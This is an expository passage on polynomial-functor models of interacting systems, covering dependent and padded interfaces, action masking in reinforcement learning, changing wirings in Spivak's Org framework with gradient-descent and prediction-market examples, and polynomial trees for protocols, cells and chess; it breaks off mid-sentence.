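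The round trip that starts from $2y^2$ does lose information. When the eye is shut, light and dark both become the tick, which then becomes dark, so a machine that could see through its lid now behaves as if the input were always dark.

The same construction works for every polynomial whose positions all have at least one direction, provided the common input set is at least as large as each set of directions. For example, the padded adding machine accepts a pair of numbers at every position, and treats the pair as a tick while it is busy. In all these cases the padded machine has the same states and outputs as the original, so dependent inputs add no computing power.

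### A position with no directions

Padding fails for the engineer's socket, $y^2 + 1$, which accepts nothing once it is off. There are no maps from $y^2 + 1$ to $2y^2$, just as there were none to $y^2 + y$, because there is no function from a non-empty set of directions to the empty set at "off". There are 25 maps from $2y^2$ to $y^2 + 1$.

The sceptic can reply by rebuilding the machine instead of mapping the interface. If every input that arrives at "off" leaves the state unchanged, the socket will show "off" forever. The two versions look much alike to someone who watches only the socket, but under the tensor only the original stops the phone beside it. Modellers want the padded behaviour for most lasting agents, so the sceptic loses little by making this change.

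The difference matters more for processes that are supposed to finish. In Niu and Spivak's treatment, an ordinary automaton, which reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it, has the interface $2y^A$, where $A$ is the set of symbols. Their halting version has the interface $y^A + 1$ and accepts a string only if it first reaches an accepting state at the end of the string. For example, a machine that reads only the letter $a$ might start in a rejecting state and alternate between rejecting and accepting. The ordinary version accepts every string of odd length, but the halting version accepts only the string $a$ because it can't read anything after the first letter.

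### What dependence adds

Padding can simulate the eye, so the argument for dependent inputs depends on what they rule out. With the interface $y^2 + y$, no machine can react to light while shut, because there is no light input at that position. With $2y^2$ there is one, so someone has to check that each machine ignores it. An engineer who can't see inside a padded eye and doesn't know how many states it has can't confirm this by testing. However many signals she tries, some machine would pass all her tests and still react to the next flash.

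Niu and Spivak build a file-reader with a fixed interface and another with a changing one. The fixed version always accepts the same inputs, which are a request for a range of characters or the command "continue". They call it "rather awkward" that a user can still say "continue" when the reader has finished, or request a new range in the middle of the old one. In the second version, the reader is either ready, when it accepts a range, or busy, when it accepts only "advance". A file of three characters has six possible ranges, and the second version uses one state for each. Three of these states are ready and three are busy, so the reader needs $3 \times 6 + 3 \times 1 = 21$ rules. If all six states had to handle all seven inputs, there would be 42 rules, half of them for inputs that make no sense in the reader's current state.

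A changing interface also rules out unneeded connections. An environment for the padded eye must specify an input even when the eye is shut, so there are four memoryless environments instead of two. The extra choices have no effect if the eye ignores light while shut, but if a faulty eye responds to it, they allow a mistake that $y^2 + y$ excludes.

A computer can enforce this exclusion. In programming, a type specifies which values an expression may take, and before a program runs, a type checker rejects it if it breaks that specification. A dependent type may vary with a value, as the set of directions varies with the position. *Sequential decision problems, dependent types and generic solutions* (Botta, Jansson and colleagues, 2016) uses such types for problems in which someone makes a series of choices and collects rewards. In the running example, a decision maker stands in one of five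 columns, $a$ to $e$, and may move left, ahead or right, but cannot move left from $a$ or right from $e$. With columns as positions and moves as directions, the polynomial is $3y^3 + 2y^2$.

A policy assigns one allowed move to every column, so it is a section of this polynomial. There are $3^3 \times 2^2 = 108$ policies. If all three moves were available everywhere, there would be $3^5 = 243$, and the other 135 would take the decision maker off the edge from at least one column. A program containing one of those 135 policies does not compile in Idris, the language Botta and colleagues use.

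Checking each move separately does not ensure that the process can continue. Botta and colleagues show this by closing some columns at certain times. Suppose only column $e$ is open at the third step. A decision maker who starts at $a$ can make two permitted moves but then has none left, because even three moves to the right would reach only $d$. Botta and colleagues therefore add a condition called viability. Every state is viable for zero steps, and a state is viable for $n + 1$ steps if some move from it leads to a state viable for $n$ steps. Their policies apply only to viable states and choose only moves that keep the process going. The user has to prove or assume viability, because the list of moves in each column does not establish it.

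These guarantees also apply only to the model. If the real eyelid lets some light through, a program based on $y^2 + y$ will still pass the type checker, but it will describe the eye incorrectly.

### Decision processes with varying actions

The choice between dependent and padded interfaces also arises in reinforcement learning. The standard model there is the Markov decision process, in which an agent sees a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state with a probability that depends on the current state and action. *Categorical semantics of compositional reinforcement learning* (2022) defines this process with a separate set of actions $A_s$ for each state $s \in S$, and treats a fixed set $A_0$ as a special case. The interface of the agent's environment is the polynomial $\sum_{s} y^{A_s}$ in general and the monomial $Sy^{A_0}$ when the action set is fixed.

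So the theory of decision processes could already handle dependent actions without polynomial functors. In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) say that varying actions only make the notation of the classical theory more burdensome. They attribute the preference for a fixed set to hardware. Graphics processors are fast when they apply one operation to a whole table of states and actions, and rows of different lengths make this harder. A mask keeps the table rectangular. In their own model, an invalid action leads to an added "cemetery" state, where the agent receives no reward and stays until the next episode.

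Some problems favour the padded form for better reasons than speed. In one such problem, actions are available at random, as when a road is closed on some days. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (2018) notes that including the set of available actions in the state makes the number of states grow exponentially with the number of actions. A polynomial has the same growth, because each position fixes which directions are available. If any subset of 20 actions can be available, each situation splits into $2^{20}$ positions, or more than a million. The 2018 paper avoids this growth by proving that, in its setting, the long-run value of taking an available action does not depend on which other actions are available then. A learner can therefore store one value per state and action, and skip the unavailable actions on each visit.

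Dependent interfaces have a harder problem when nobody knows which actions are valid. Reboul and colleagues describe a program that designs buildings, where each action refines the design and the only way to check whether the result meets the constraints is to run a long simulation. Nobody can list the valid actions in advance, so the agent must be able to try an action before anyone knows whether it is allowed. The natural interface is then the padded one, where an action can be refused.

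They study how efficiently an agent can learn such a mask. In their model, every attempt reveals an exact score that depends linearly on $d$ known features of the state and action, and the sign of the score determines whether the action is valid. An agent that never tries an action it could have known to be invalid makes at most $d$ mistakes. They also ran 1,000 random problems with ten states and five actions, in which the mask changed slightly from one task to the next. Agents that started near the old mask did much better than agents that started from scratch.

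### What masks do to a learner

Unused inputs are harmless in a machine designed by hand if the rules for them are right. A learning agent has to discover that they are useless, and this can damage what it learns about the useful ones. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in Craftax, a game of crafting and dungeon exploration with 43 actions. One action, "descend", works only on a staircase. When an untrained agent tries it elsewhere, it gains nothing, and training makes the agent less likely to choose that action. Because the agent's neural network uses the same parameters in all situations, the agent also becomes less likely to choose "descend" on staircases it has not yet reached.

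Without a mask, the probability of "descend" on a staircase fell from 1 in 43 to below 1 in 10,000 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 1 in 100 for over 100 million frames. With a mask, it remained at one half or more. The final scores were much closer, so padding seems to have slowed these agents' training more than it reduced their final skill. Over four training runs of the strongest type of network, agents averaged 45.6 with the mask and 43.9 without it. In a simpler variant of the game, the unmasked agents scored slightly higher, at 19.2 compared with 18.9.

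Removing the mask after training had a far larger effect: the average fell from 45.6 to −0.9. The masked agents had never needed to learn when an action was valid. When Zabounidis and colleagues also trained the network to predict validity, and used its predictions in place of the mask, the agents scored 43.2. Huang and Ontañón (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that their masked agents still behaved usefully without the mask, so the collapse is not inevitable. But an agent trained only on a dependent interface may do badly on a padded one, even though the valid actions and their effects are the same.

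Penalties are the older alternative to masks, and Huang and Ontañón found that they worked poorly as the number of invalid actions grew. *VAM* (2026), a study of chess, relates the two through a model in which a move outside the mask incurs a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. A finite penalty only discourages such moves, but as it grows without limit, the best policy gives them probability zero. Even then, the moves stay on the list of actions, so a badly trained agent can still choose one.

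### When the list itself changes

Padding also requires someone to know the full list of inputs before the system starts. The sceptic can always propose a longer list, and can object to polynomial trees in the same way, since one large polynomial might seem to replace them.

*Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) reports a small experiment in which an agent on a nine-by-nine grid gained a "jump" action at episode 300 of 400. The paper's learner added a row of zeros for the new action to its table of action values and went back to exploring. Over 1,000 trials it found a better route, while a standard learner that had almost stopped exploring kept to its old one. A spare row in the table from the start would probably have worked just as well, because the standard learner needed something to make it try the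 new action.

*Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that lose actions as well as agents that gain them. The agents learned three versions of a grid task in turn, with either three, five and then seven actions or seven, five and then three. Each method had ten runs. The paper's method first learns to represent actions by their effects, then chooses an effect and translates it into whichever actions are available. The rival methods were given the largest action set in advance, as the sceptic would recommend. Scores are average returns over all three versions after training, and an agent that could use every action throughout scored 0.94.

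| Method | Actions added | Actions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Retraining one network on each version in turn | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Training on each version independently | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Losing actions did more harm than gaining them, and giving the simpler methods the full list of actions in advance did not prevent the harm. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of padding, because the methods also differ in how they learn and what they retain.

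## How can the wiring between systems change while they run?

When several systems run together, the wiring between them determines where each system's inputs come from. This wiring can change while every interface stays the same.

### Wiring diagrams as maps

Engineers draw a wiring diagram as boxes inside a larger box, with wires that carry signals between them. In a standard example from Niu and Spivak, the inner boxes are a plant, such as a power station, and its controller. The plant receives a signal from outside, in a set $A$, and a command from the controller, in a set $B$. Its output, in a set $C$, goes both to the outside and back to the controller. All three boxes have fixed interfaces:

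$$\text{Plant} = Cy^{AB}, \qquad \text{Controller} = By^{C}, \qquad \text{System} = Cy^{A}.$$

Here $AB$ is the set of pairs with one element from $A$ and one from $B$. The diagram is a map of polynomials from the tensor of the inner boxes to the outer box,

$$\text{Plant} \otimes \text{Controller} \to \text{System}.$$

The forward half sends the outputs $c$ and $b$ to $c$, because only the plant's output leaves the system. The backward half takes a signal $a$ from outside and sends $a$ and $b$ to the plant and $c$ to the controller. Composing the plant and the controller with this map produces a single system with the outer interface.

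Two boxes with fixed wiring can compute the repeating digits of 1/7, as in one of Niu and Spivak's exercises. One box divides a number by 7 and outputs the quotient and remainder. The other multiplies the remainder by 10 and sends the result back. Starting from 10, the quotients are 1, 4, 2, 8, 5 and 7, with a 0 between each digit and the next because the number takes two steps to go around the loop. Each box keeps only the result of its latest input, so the system relies on the loop to carry the calculation from one digit to the next.

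Ordinary wires can carry a signal, copy it or leave it unused, but they can't alter it or combine it with another. Spivak notes in his 2026 paper that wiring diagrams are therefore only a small part of the maps between monomials. Suppose every wire in the plant diagram carries one bit. Each of the three inner inputs can come from the outside signal, the plant or the controller, and the outer output can come from either inner box, so there are $3^3 \times 2 = 54$ wiring diagrams. But there are $2^4 \times 8^8$ maps, or about 268 million. One that isn't a wiring diagram sends the controller the opposite of the plant's output.

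### Routing that depends on outputs

The backward half of a map can also use the current positions to decide where a signal comes from. Spivak's 2020 paper has a company that switches between two suppliers, and the same expression describes a worker who takes parts from the left or the right. The worker has the interface $2y^W$, where $W$ is the set of parts and the two positions are "left" and "right". Each supplier has the interface $Wy$, so it offers a part and receives only a tick. The wiring is a map

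$$2y^W \otimes Wy \otimes Wy \to y.$$

Its backward half gives the worker the left supplier's part if the worker shows "left", and the right supplier's part otherwise.

Suppose each part is either sound or faulty, and the worker switches suppliers after receiving a faulty one. The left supplier repeats the pattern sound, sound, faulty, and the right supplier alternates between sound and faulty.

| Step | Worker shows | Left offers | Right offers | Worker receives |
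|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | sound | sound | sound |
| 2 | left | sound | faulty | sound |
| 3 | left | faulty | sound | faulty |
| 4 | right | sound | faulty | faulty |
| 5 | left | sound | sound | sound |

The worker's interface is a monomial, so the worker accepts the same parts on both sides and only the connection changes. In Niu and Spivak's version, one supplier makes gizmos from a set $G$ and the other makes widgets from a set $W$. The company's interface is then $y^G + y^W$, and changing suppliers also changes what the company can receive.

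With two kinds of part, there are eight joint positions and two possible inputs for each, which makes $2^8 = 256$ maps. Two of these are ordinary wiring diagrams, one for each supplier. Another gives the worker a sound part whenever either supplier offers one, regardless of the worker's own position. This map needs no memory and would have prevented the worker from receiving either faulty part in the table, but no fixed wire could implement it.

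### Networks inside networks

In *Nesting of dynamical systems and mode-dependent networks*, Spivak and Tan (2015) worked out an earlier form of this idea without polynomials. They give each box a set of modes, and each mode its own list of input and output ports. A mode-dependent network then assigns a wiring diagram to every combination of the inner boxes' modes.

A box's state can hold more than its mode. One example is a nerve cell in the retina with three modes: ready, firing and recovering. The cell receives light only when it is ready. Its state also includes a number $a$ for how far it has adapted to light. The mode determines which wires are live, and $a$ affects only what the cell does next. A ready cell fires if the light $x$ exceeds $a$ by at least a threshold $\alpha$, and $a$ then rises by $x/\beta$. On all other steps, the cell divides $a$ by $\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta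 = 2$ and a steady light of 0.55, a ready cell that starts with $a = 0$ fires at once, and $a$ rises to 0.275. By the time the cell is ready again, $a$ has fallen to about 0.07. The light now exceeds it by only 0.48, so the cell stays silent for a step before it fires again.

Nesting was the hard part. An eye is a network of such cells, and it is also one box in a model of the visual system. An engineer can wire the cells into an eye and then wire the eye, as a single box, into the larger network, or she can wire every cell into the larger network directly. Both methods must give the same outputs and next states.

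Spivak and Tan warn that definitions which look workable can fail this requirement. For instance, suppose the larger network's wiring depended on details of the cells that the eye's box left out. Once the engineer replaced the cells with the box, she could no longer tell which wiring to use. Spivak and Tan's definition avoids this by making every network also assign a mode to its outer box. If the inner boxes have modes $m$, the inner network uses the wiring $\epsilon_0(m)$ and gives its outer box the mode $\sigma_0(m)$. The larger network chooses its wiring $\epsilon_1$ from that mode alone, so the combined wiring is

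$$\epsilon(m) = \epsilon_1(\sigma_0(m)) \circ \epsilon_0(m).$$

They then substitute the rules for one level into the rules for the next to prove that the two methods agree. Their networks form an operad, a collection of many-to-one operations that can be plugged into one another consistently.

Spivak's 2020 reformulation makes most of this machinery unnecessary. It combines modes and ports in a polynomial, with one position for each pair of mode and output. If we ignore the wire that runs from the nerve cell back to itself, and let the cell show 0 or 1 in each mode, its interface is $2y^{[0,1]} + 4y$. A network becomes a map of polynomials, and nesting becomes composition of maps. Composition in a category is associative, so the order in which the engineer assembles the parts no longer matters, and she doesn't have to prove this separately. However, the polynomial doesn't record whether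 two positions differ in mode or only in output.

Spivak and Tan prefer to put the rule for blinking in a separate box for the pons, the part of the brainstem that controls the reflex. The pons receives signals from the eye's cells and signals the eyes to open or shut. The eye could instead close itself when enough of its cells fire, but with a separate pons, a modeller can change the reflex by rewiring the diagram, without rewriting the rules inside the eye.

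### Wiring with a memory

In all these examples, only the boxes have states. The wiring can't record that a connection has broken, so in Niu and Spivak's model of a breaking bond, the blocks must do it. Two blocks pull on each other, and each also feels a force from outside. Each block shows either the force it exerts on the other or the word "snapped". If the two forces add up to 100 or more, both blocks move to "snapped" and stay there; otherwise, each block passes on the latest outside force at the next step. Suppose the blocks start with no force between them, and outside forces of 60 and 30 arrive, followed by 70 and 40. The bond holds under the first pair, which totals 90, and breaks under the second, which totals 110.

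The break lasts only because both blocks store it. The interfaces allow one block to show "snapped" while the other still exerts a force. Niu and Spivak's map has to cover that case, even though their rules never produce it. Storing the break once, in the connection, would be more natural.

For this the connection needs an interface of its own, and the internal hom provides it. For polynomials $p$ and $q$,

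$$[p,q] = \sum_{\varphi\colon p \to q} y^{\sum_{i \in p(1)} q[\varphi(i)]}.$$

A position of $[p,q]$ is a map $\varphi$ from $p$ to $q$, which is one way of wiring a $p$-system into a $q$-interface. A direction at $\varphi$ is a pair consisting of a position $i$ that the inner system outputs and a direction that arrives from outside at $\varphi(i)$. Together with $\varphi$, this pair determines everything that passes through the connection in one step.

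The simplest check is $[2y, y]$. The interface $2y$ belongs to a system that shows one of two signals and receives ticks. There is just one map from $2y$ to $y$, because the tick is the only direction at either position. So $[2y, y]$ has one position. Its directions are pairs of a signal and a tick, and there are two of these. Therefore

$$[2y, y] = y^2.$$

There is only one way to connect this system, but a connection with memory can still record which signals have passed.

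The eye and the engineer's socket give a fuller example. The ten maps from $y^2 + y$ to $y^2 + 1$ become the ten positions of the internal hom. Four maps keep the socket live for both positions of the eye and have $2 + 2 = 4$ directions each. Five keep it live for only one position of the eye and have two directions each. The last map always switches the socket off and has no directions. The internal hom is therefore $4y^4 + 5y^2 + 1$.

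A system on $[p,q]$ has a set of states, and each state $s$ comes with a map $\text{act}_s\colon p \to q$, the wiring in force while the system is in that state. An update rule takes what flowed through the wiring and returns the next state, which determines the next wiring. *Building dynamic structures* (Jarvis, 2024) gives a small example with two states. In one state, a box receives the first of another box's two outputs, and in the other state it receives the second.

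Suppose a purchasing office now chooses the worker's supplier. The worker accepts a part and outputs nothing, so its interface is $y^W$. With two kinds of part, there are 16 maps from $Wy \otimes Wy \otimes y^W$ to $y$, and the internal hom is $16y^4$. The office uses two of the 16 positions, one for each supplier. The four directions are the pairs of parts that the suppliers may offer, so the office learns about both parts, including the one the worker doesn't receive. It can switch suppliers when the current supplier's part is faulty and the other's is sound. The worker still receives the faulty part, because the office sees the parts during one step and the switch takes effect in the next.

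In *Learners' Languages*, Spivak compares such a system to an officer in charge of an organization. The officer decides how the employees' outputs reach each other and the outside world, watches what they do and how the world responds, and may then reorganize them. The comparison also suits an agent that manages other agents. The definition also covers a simple logic gate, which corresponds to an officer who has only one state and so never reorganizes the employees.

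A modeller can always redraw a changing wiring as an extra system beside the others, with a fixed map connecting them all, because maps from $r \otimes p$ to $q$ match maps from $r$ to $[p,q]$. In the supplier example, the office would become a fourth box. Treating it as wiring instead lets the modeller study it, and join it to other changing wirings, before deciding what goes inside the boxes.

### Org

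To join changing wirings in this way, we need a rule for composing them. Spivak introduced one, called Sys, in *Learners' Languages*. In a talk that September, he called the framework Org, and later papers use that name.

The objects of Org are polynomials, and an arrow from $p$ to $q$ is a changing wiring, defined as a system on $[p,q]$. If a wiring from $p$ to $q$ has states $S$ and a wiring from $q$ to $r$ has states $T$, their composite has states $S \times T$. At each step, an output of $p$ goes forward through both current wirings, and an input at $r$ comes back through both. Each wiring then updates its state based on what passed through it. To wire several boxes into one, we replace $p$ with the tensor product of the boxes' polynomials.

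*Dynamic Operads, Dynamic Categories* (Shapiro and Spivak, 2022) uses Org to define structures whose arrows change with use. In a dynamic category, each object $a$ has a polynomial $p_a$, and the arrows from $a$ to $b$ are the states of a system on $[p_a, p_b]$. When signals pass through an arrow, the update may replace it with another arrow between the same objects. Identity arrows never change. The main condition is that updating two arrows separately and then composing them must give the same result as composing them first and then updating the composite. A dynamic operad applies the same idea to operations with many inputs and one output, and a dynamic monoidal category also allows many outputs.

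The condition on composites is Spivak and Tan's nesting requirement applied to how connections learn. Many plausible learning rules fail it, so it matters that Shapiro and Spivak prove two rules already in use satisfy it.

### Gradient descent

A neural network computes an output from an input using adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. Brendan Fong, Spivak and Rémy Tuyéras had earlier described a trainable box by a set of weights and three functions. One computes the output, another updates the weights, and the third, called the request, sends a training signal back to whatever supplied the input. Without the request, boxes can't be trained in series, because the first box gets no training signal from the second. Spivak shows in *Learners' Languages* that such a box, with inputs in $A$ and outputs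 in $B$, is exactly a system on $[Ay^A, By^B]$. The weights are the system's states, the output and request functions make up its current map, and the update function gives its next state.

In Shapiro and Spivak's construction, every wire has in effect the interface $\mathbb{R}y^{\mathbb{R}}$. A number goes forward, and a number comes back to indicate how far the first should move. A state consists of a number of weights, a differentiable function $f$ and the current weights $w$. For an input $x$ and feedback $e$, one step goes as follows:

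- The box sends $f(w,x)$ forward.
- It sends $\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} e$ back as feedback to the source of $x$.
- It replaces $w$ by $w + \varepsilon \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top} e$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small fixed learning rate.

For example, two boxes in series might each multiply the input it receives by its own weight. The weights are 2 and 3, the input is 1, and the learning rate is 0.05. The output is 6 and the right answer is 7, so the feedback is 1.

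| Box | Input | Weight | Output | Feedback received | Feedback sent back | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2.15 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3.1 |

The second box multiplies its feedback by its weight and sends the result, 3, back to the first box. With the new weights, the same input gives $2.15 \times 3.1 = 6.665$, which is closer to 7.

We can also treat the pair as one box with two weights and the function $f(w_1, w_2, x) = w_2 w_1 x$. Its derivatives with respect to the weights are 3 and 2, so gradient descent adds 0.15 to the first weight and 0.1 to the second, as before. The two calculations agree only because the second box uses its old weight to compute the feedback. If it updated first and sent back 3.1, the first weight would become 2.155 instead of 2.15. Shapiro and Spivak prove that the calculations agree for all such networks, whether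 the boxes run in series or side by side. In series, this follows from the chain rule.

The feedback arrives through the outer interface, so the environment has to supply it. The construction itself does not include the right answer. When the feedback is zero, the weights don't change. Jarvis reports that the construction does not require real numbers. It works wherever functions have a suitable reverse derivative, including ordinary polynomials with natural number coefficients, and it allows other rules for updating the weights.

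### A prediction market

Shapiro and Spivak's other example is a market in which traders forecast an event and gain or lose influence according to how well they did. They describe this influence as trust or reputation, and Spivak's 2026 paper describes it as wealth. Let $X$ be a finite set of outcomes and let $\Delta_X^+$ be the set of probability distributions on $X$ that give every outcome a probability above zero. Each trader announces a distribution and then learns the outcome, so the interface is

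$$p = \Delta_X^+ y^X.$$

The market has the same interface. A state of a market with $n$ traders is a list of shares of wealth $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$ that add up to 1. In that state, the wiring combines the traders' forecasts $\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_n$ into the weighted average $\sum_i \mu_i \gamma_i$, and passes the outcome back to everyone. If the outcome is $x$, the new shares are

$$\mu_i' = \frac{\mu_i\,\gamma_i(x)}{\sum_j \mu_j\,\gamma_j(x)}.$$

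Suppose Ann and Ben each hold half the wealth. Ann gives rain a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.4, so the market's forecast is 0.6. If it rains, Ann's share becomes $0.4/0.6 = 2/3$ and Ben's falls to $1/3$. If they repeat their forecasts the next day, the market's forecast is 2/3, closer to Ann's. If that day is dry, Ann's share drops to 2/5 and Ben's rises to 3/5. The wires still connect the same parties, but the weight of each trader's forecast in the market's forecast changes after each outcome.

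Because the market and the trader have the same interface, a market can be a trader in a larger market. Suppose "Ben" is really a syndicate in which Cleo and Dan have equal shares, with forecasts of 0.7 and 0.1. The syndicate's forecast is still 0.4. When it rains on the first day, we can work out everyone's wealth in two ways:

- **In two levels.** The syndicate's share falls to 1/3. Inside the syndicate, Cleo's share rises to $0.35/0.4 = 7/8$. Cleo therefore holds $1/3 \times 7/8 = 7/24$ of all the wealth, and Dan holds 1/24.
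- **In one market.** Ann, Cleo and Dan start with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Multiplying by their forecasts gives 0.4, 0.175 and 0.025, which add up to 0.6. Their new shares are 2/3, 7/24 and 1/24.

Shapiro and Spivak prove that the results always match. The syndicate's forecast appears as a numerator in the outer market and a denominator in the inner one, so it cancels.

Rules that adjust wealth less sharply may not have this property. Suppose the market multiplied each share by the square root of the trader's forecast before rescaling. After the same rainy day, Ann would have about 59 percent of the wealth in the two-level calculation but 61 percent in the single market, so her wealth would depend on whether her rivals had registered as a syndicate.

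The ban on zero probabilities prevents division by zero and protects traders from ruin. A trader who gave the actual outcome no chance would lose their whole share, and the rule could never restore it. The ban also means that this market never cuts a connection completely, though a poor forecaster's influence may shrink towards zero.

### What stays fixed

Shapiro and Spivak call their framework an "accounting system". It requires a modeller to state when connections change and what the change depends on, and it checks that the answer is consistent across levels. It doesn't explain why an organization adopts a particular rule or show whether the rule serves anyone's ends. *Dynamic Arrangements in Economic Theory* (2023) borrows the framework and applies Org to economic decisions, with positions representing problems and directions representing their solutions, because a more rigid model could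 not capture how economic interactions change.

The main limit, according to Spivak's 2026 paper, is that each box in Org keeps one polynomial for all time. An eye in Org can still open and shut, but an update to the wiring can only choose another map between the same polynomials. The traders in a rain market can't start to forecast snow unless snow was already among the outcomes. In gradient descent, the state includes the function $f$ and the number of weights, but the update changes only the values of the weights, so a network with three outputs never gains a fourth.

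The number of boxes stays fixed too. A market with three traders has its own state set, and no update can move it into the state set for four. A modeller who expects a fourth trader to join can include a silent one from the start, much as the padded interfaces included unused inputs. In OrgTr, Spivak's 2026 extension of Org, what passes through a connection can change the polynomials at its ends as well as the wiring.

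## What if interaction reshapes the interface itself?

Suppose an open eye can receive dark, light or a flash, and a shut eye receives only a tick, so its interface is $y^3 + y$. If a flash blinds the eye, the lid still opens and shuts, but the eye receives only a tick in either position, so its interface becomes $2y$. Neither polynomial describes the eye for its whole life, because $y^3 + y$ still requires a rule for how the open eye responds to light after it is blinded, while $2y$ leaves out the light it could receive before.

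A stem cell that turns into a neuron with fewer receptors poses the same problem. Rewiring doesn't help in either case, because Org can change what feeds into a box but not which signals the box can accept.

Spivak's February 2026 paper replaces the single polynomial with a polynomial tree. Each node carries a polynomial, the interface at that moment, and has one branch for each output-input pair the interface allows. After each round, the system follows the branch for the output it showed and the input it received, and the polynomial at the next node is its new interface.

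The eye starts with four such pairs. Three (open with dark, open with light, and shut with a tick) lead to a copy of the same tree. The fourth, open with a flash, leads to a tree with $2y$ at every node. Spivak calls a tree with the same polynomial everywhere a constant tree and marks it with a bar, so this one is $\overline{2y}$. The blinded eye can't recover, because no branch of this tree leads back to $y^3 + y$.

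### A polynomial whose positions are polynomials

A behaviour tree has a position at each node and one branch for each direction. Spivak constructs polynomial trees the same way, but this requires a polynomial whose positions stand for polynomials.

The first ingredient is the universe polynomial. Choose a collection of sizes that sets may have, such as the finite sizes 0, 1, 2 and so on. The universe polynomial has one position for each size, and the position for size $n$ has $n$ directions:

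$$u = 1 + y + y^2 + y^3 + \cdots$$

With finite sizes, this is the polynomial for lists. Larger collections of sizes also work if they include the size of every sum and product of a family of allowed sets. A protocol that sends text needs infinite sizes, because there are infinitely many strings.

Substituting $u$ into itself gives a polynomial that Spivak writes as $u \triangleleft u$. A position of $u \triangleleft u$ consists of a position of $u$ and, for each of its directions, another position of $u$. This amounts to a size $n$ followed by $n$ further sizes. The healthy eye, $y^3 + y$, has two positions, one with 3 directions and the other with 1, so the position of $u \triangleleft u$ that encodes it is 2 followed by 3 and 1. Every polynomial built from the chosen sizes has a code of the same kind.

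A direction of $u \triangleleft u$ at this position consists of one of the eye's two positions and a direction at that position. There are $3 + 1 = 4$ of these, and they are the eye's four pairs of an output and an input. So a behaviour tree on $u \triangleleft u$ has a polynomial at each node and a branch for each of that polynomial's output-input pairs, which is the definition of a polynomial tree.

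A short table of states can define an infinite polynomial tree, just as it can define a behaviour tree. The eye needs two states, healthy and blind. The next state can depend only on the current state and on what passes through the interface. If the retina fails from a cause that doesn't appear in the outputs or inputs, the tree has no branch for the failure. The modeller has to add one, perhaps by giving the open eye a fourth input that stands for the failure.

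### From login to logout

Spivak's first example is a communication protocol, in which the positions are the messages a client may send and the directions are the server's possible replies. At first the client may send "login", which brings success or failure, or "quit", which brings no reply. The interface is

$$y^2 + 1.$$

After a successful login it becomes

$$Ty^T + Ty^{\mathbb{Z}} + 1,$$

where $T$ is the set of text strings. The first term is a query, which sends a string and receives one back. The second is a command called "set", which writes a string to the server and receives an integer as a status code. The 1 is "logout".

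Two trees that refer to each other give the whole protocol:

- **Out** has $y^2 + 1$ at its root. A failed login leads to Out again, and a successful one leads to In.
- **In** has $Ty^T + Ty^{\mathbb{Z}} + 1$ at its root. Every query or write leads to In again, whatever the client sends and the server replies.

A short session might run as follows:

| Round | Interface | Message | Reply | Next tree |
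|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $y^2 + 1$ | login | failure | Out |
| 2 | $y^2 + 1$ | login | success | In |
| 3 | $Ty^T + Ty^{\mathbb{Z}} + 1$ | query "city" | "Oslo" | In |
| 4 | $Ty^T + Ty^{\mathbb{Z}} + 1$ | set "city = Rome" | 0 | In |
| 5 | $Ty^T + Ty^{\mathbb{Z}} + 1$ | logout | none | none |

"Quit" and "logout" have no directions, so the tree ends there. In Spivak's version, only a failed login returns the client to $y^2 + 1$, and a client who has logged out can't log in again. To allow another login, the server has to acknowledge the logout, which changes the last term of the authenticated interface from 1 to $y$. The branch for the acknowledgement can then lead to Out. The data store in *State Machines in Types*, a tutorial for Idris, the language that Botta and colleagues use, works this way. A successful login moves the store to its logged-in state, a failed one doesn't, and a logout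 moves it back. The compiler rejects a program that tries to read the store's secret while logged out.

Two nodes can have the same polynomial but lead to different interfaces later. If the server allows three attempts, the client has the interface $y^2 + 1$ before each one, but after a third failure its interface is 1, and it can only quit.

### A cell that can die

The stem cell in Spivak's paper outputs a growth factor at some concentration and has three receptors that each detect the concentration of a signal. If $L$ is a finite set of concentration levels, the cell's interface is $Ly^{L^3}$. With two levels, low and high, this is $2y^8$. A high reading on the first receptor can turn the cell into a neuron with one receptor and the interface $Ly^L$. A high reading on the second is a growth signal that leaves the interface unchanged. A high reading on the third kills the cell, and its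 interface becomes 0, the polynomial with no positions.

The example does not specify what happens when several readings are high at once. If each reading has two levels, and death takes priority over differentiation and differentiation over growth, then four of the eight possible inputs kill the cell, two make it a neuron and two leave it unchanged.

A cell whose death is modelled as 0 has no output once dead, whereas the dead ends of earlier examples still show a last output. Every state of a running system must have an output, so Spivak gives the general condition that the system must be able to choose its outputs so that every interface it might reach has at least one position. The stem cell fails this condition because it can receive the death signal whatever it outputs, so no system can run on its tree. A modeller who wants a working cell can use 1 for death instead. If the cell has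 neighbours that should carry on living, the dead cell's interface must be $y$, because it still needs a tick, as any failed part does under the tensor.

Chess fits the same pattern. The positions are White's legal moves and the directions are Black's legal replies to each move, so the opening interface is $20y^{20}$. Each move and reply lead to a new board with its own polynomial, and together these form the game tree of chess. When White gives checkmate, Black has no replies, so the term for that move is $y^0 = 1$. Stalemate gives the same term because it also leaves Black without a legal move, but it is a draw, so the modeller has to label the outcomes to distinguish them.

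### A fresh wiring at every step

A map in **Poly** is one fixed wiring, but between polynomial trees the wiring has to keep up with the interfaces. Spivak's category **PolyTr** has polynomial trees as its objects, and a map from $p$ to $q$ begins with an ordinary map between the polynomials at their roots. The outputs and inputs that this root map matches determine which branch each tree follows. A new map then connects the next two interfaces, and so on along every path. If $p_{i,d}$ is the tree that follows output $i$ and input $d$, the definition amounts to

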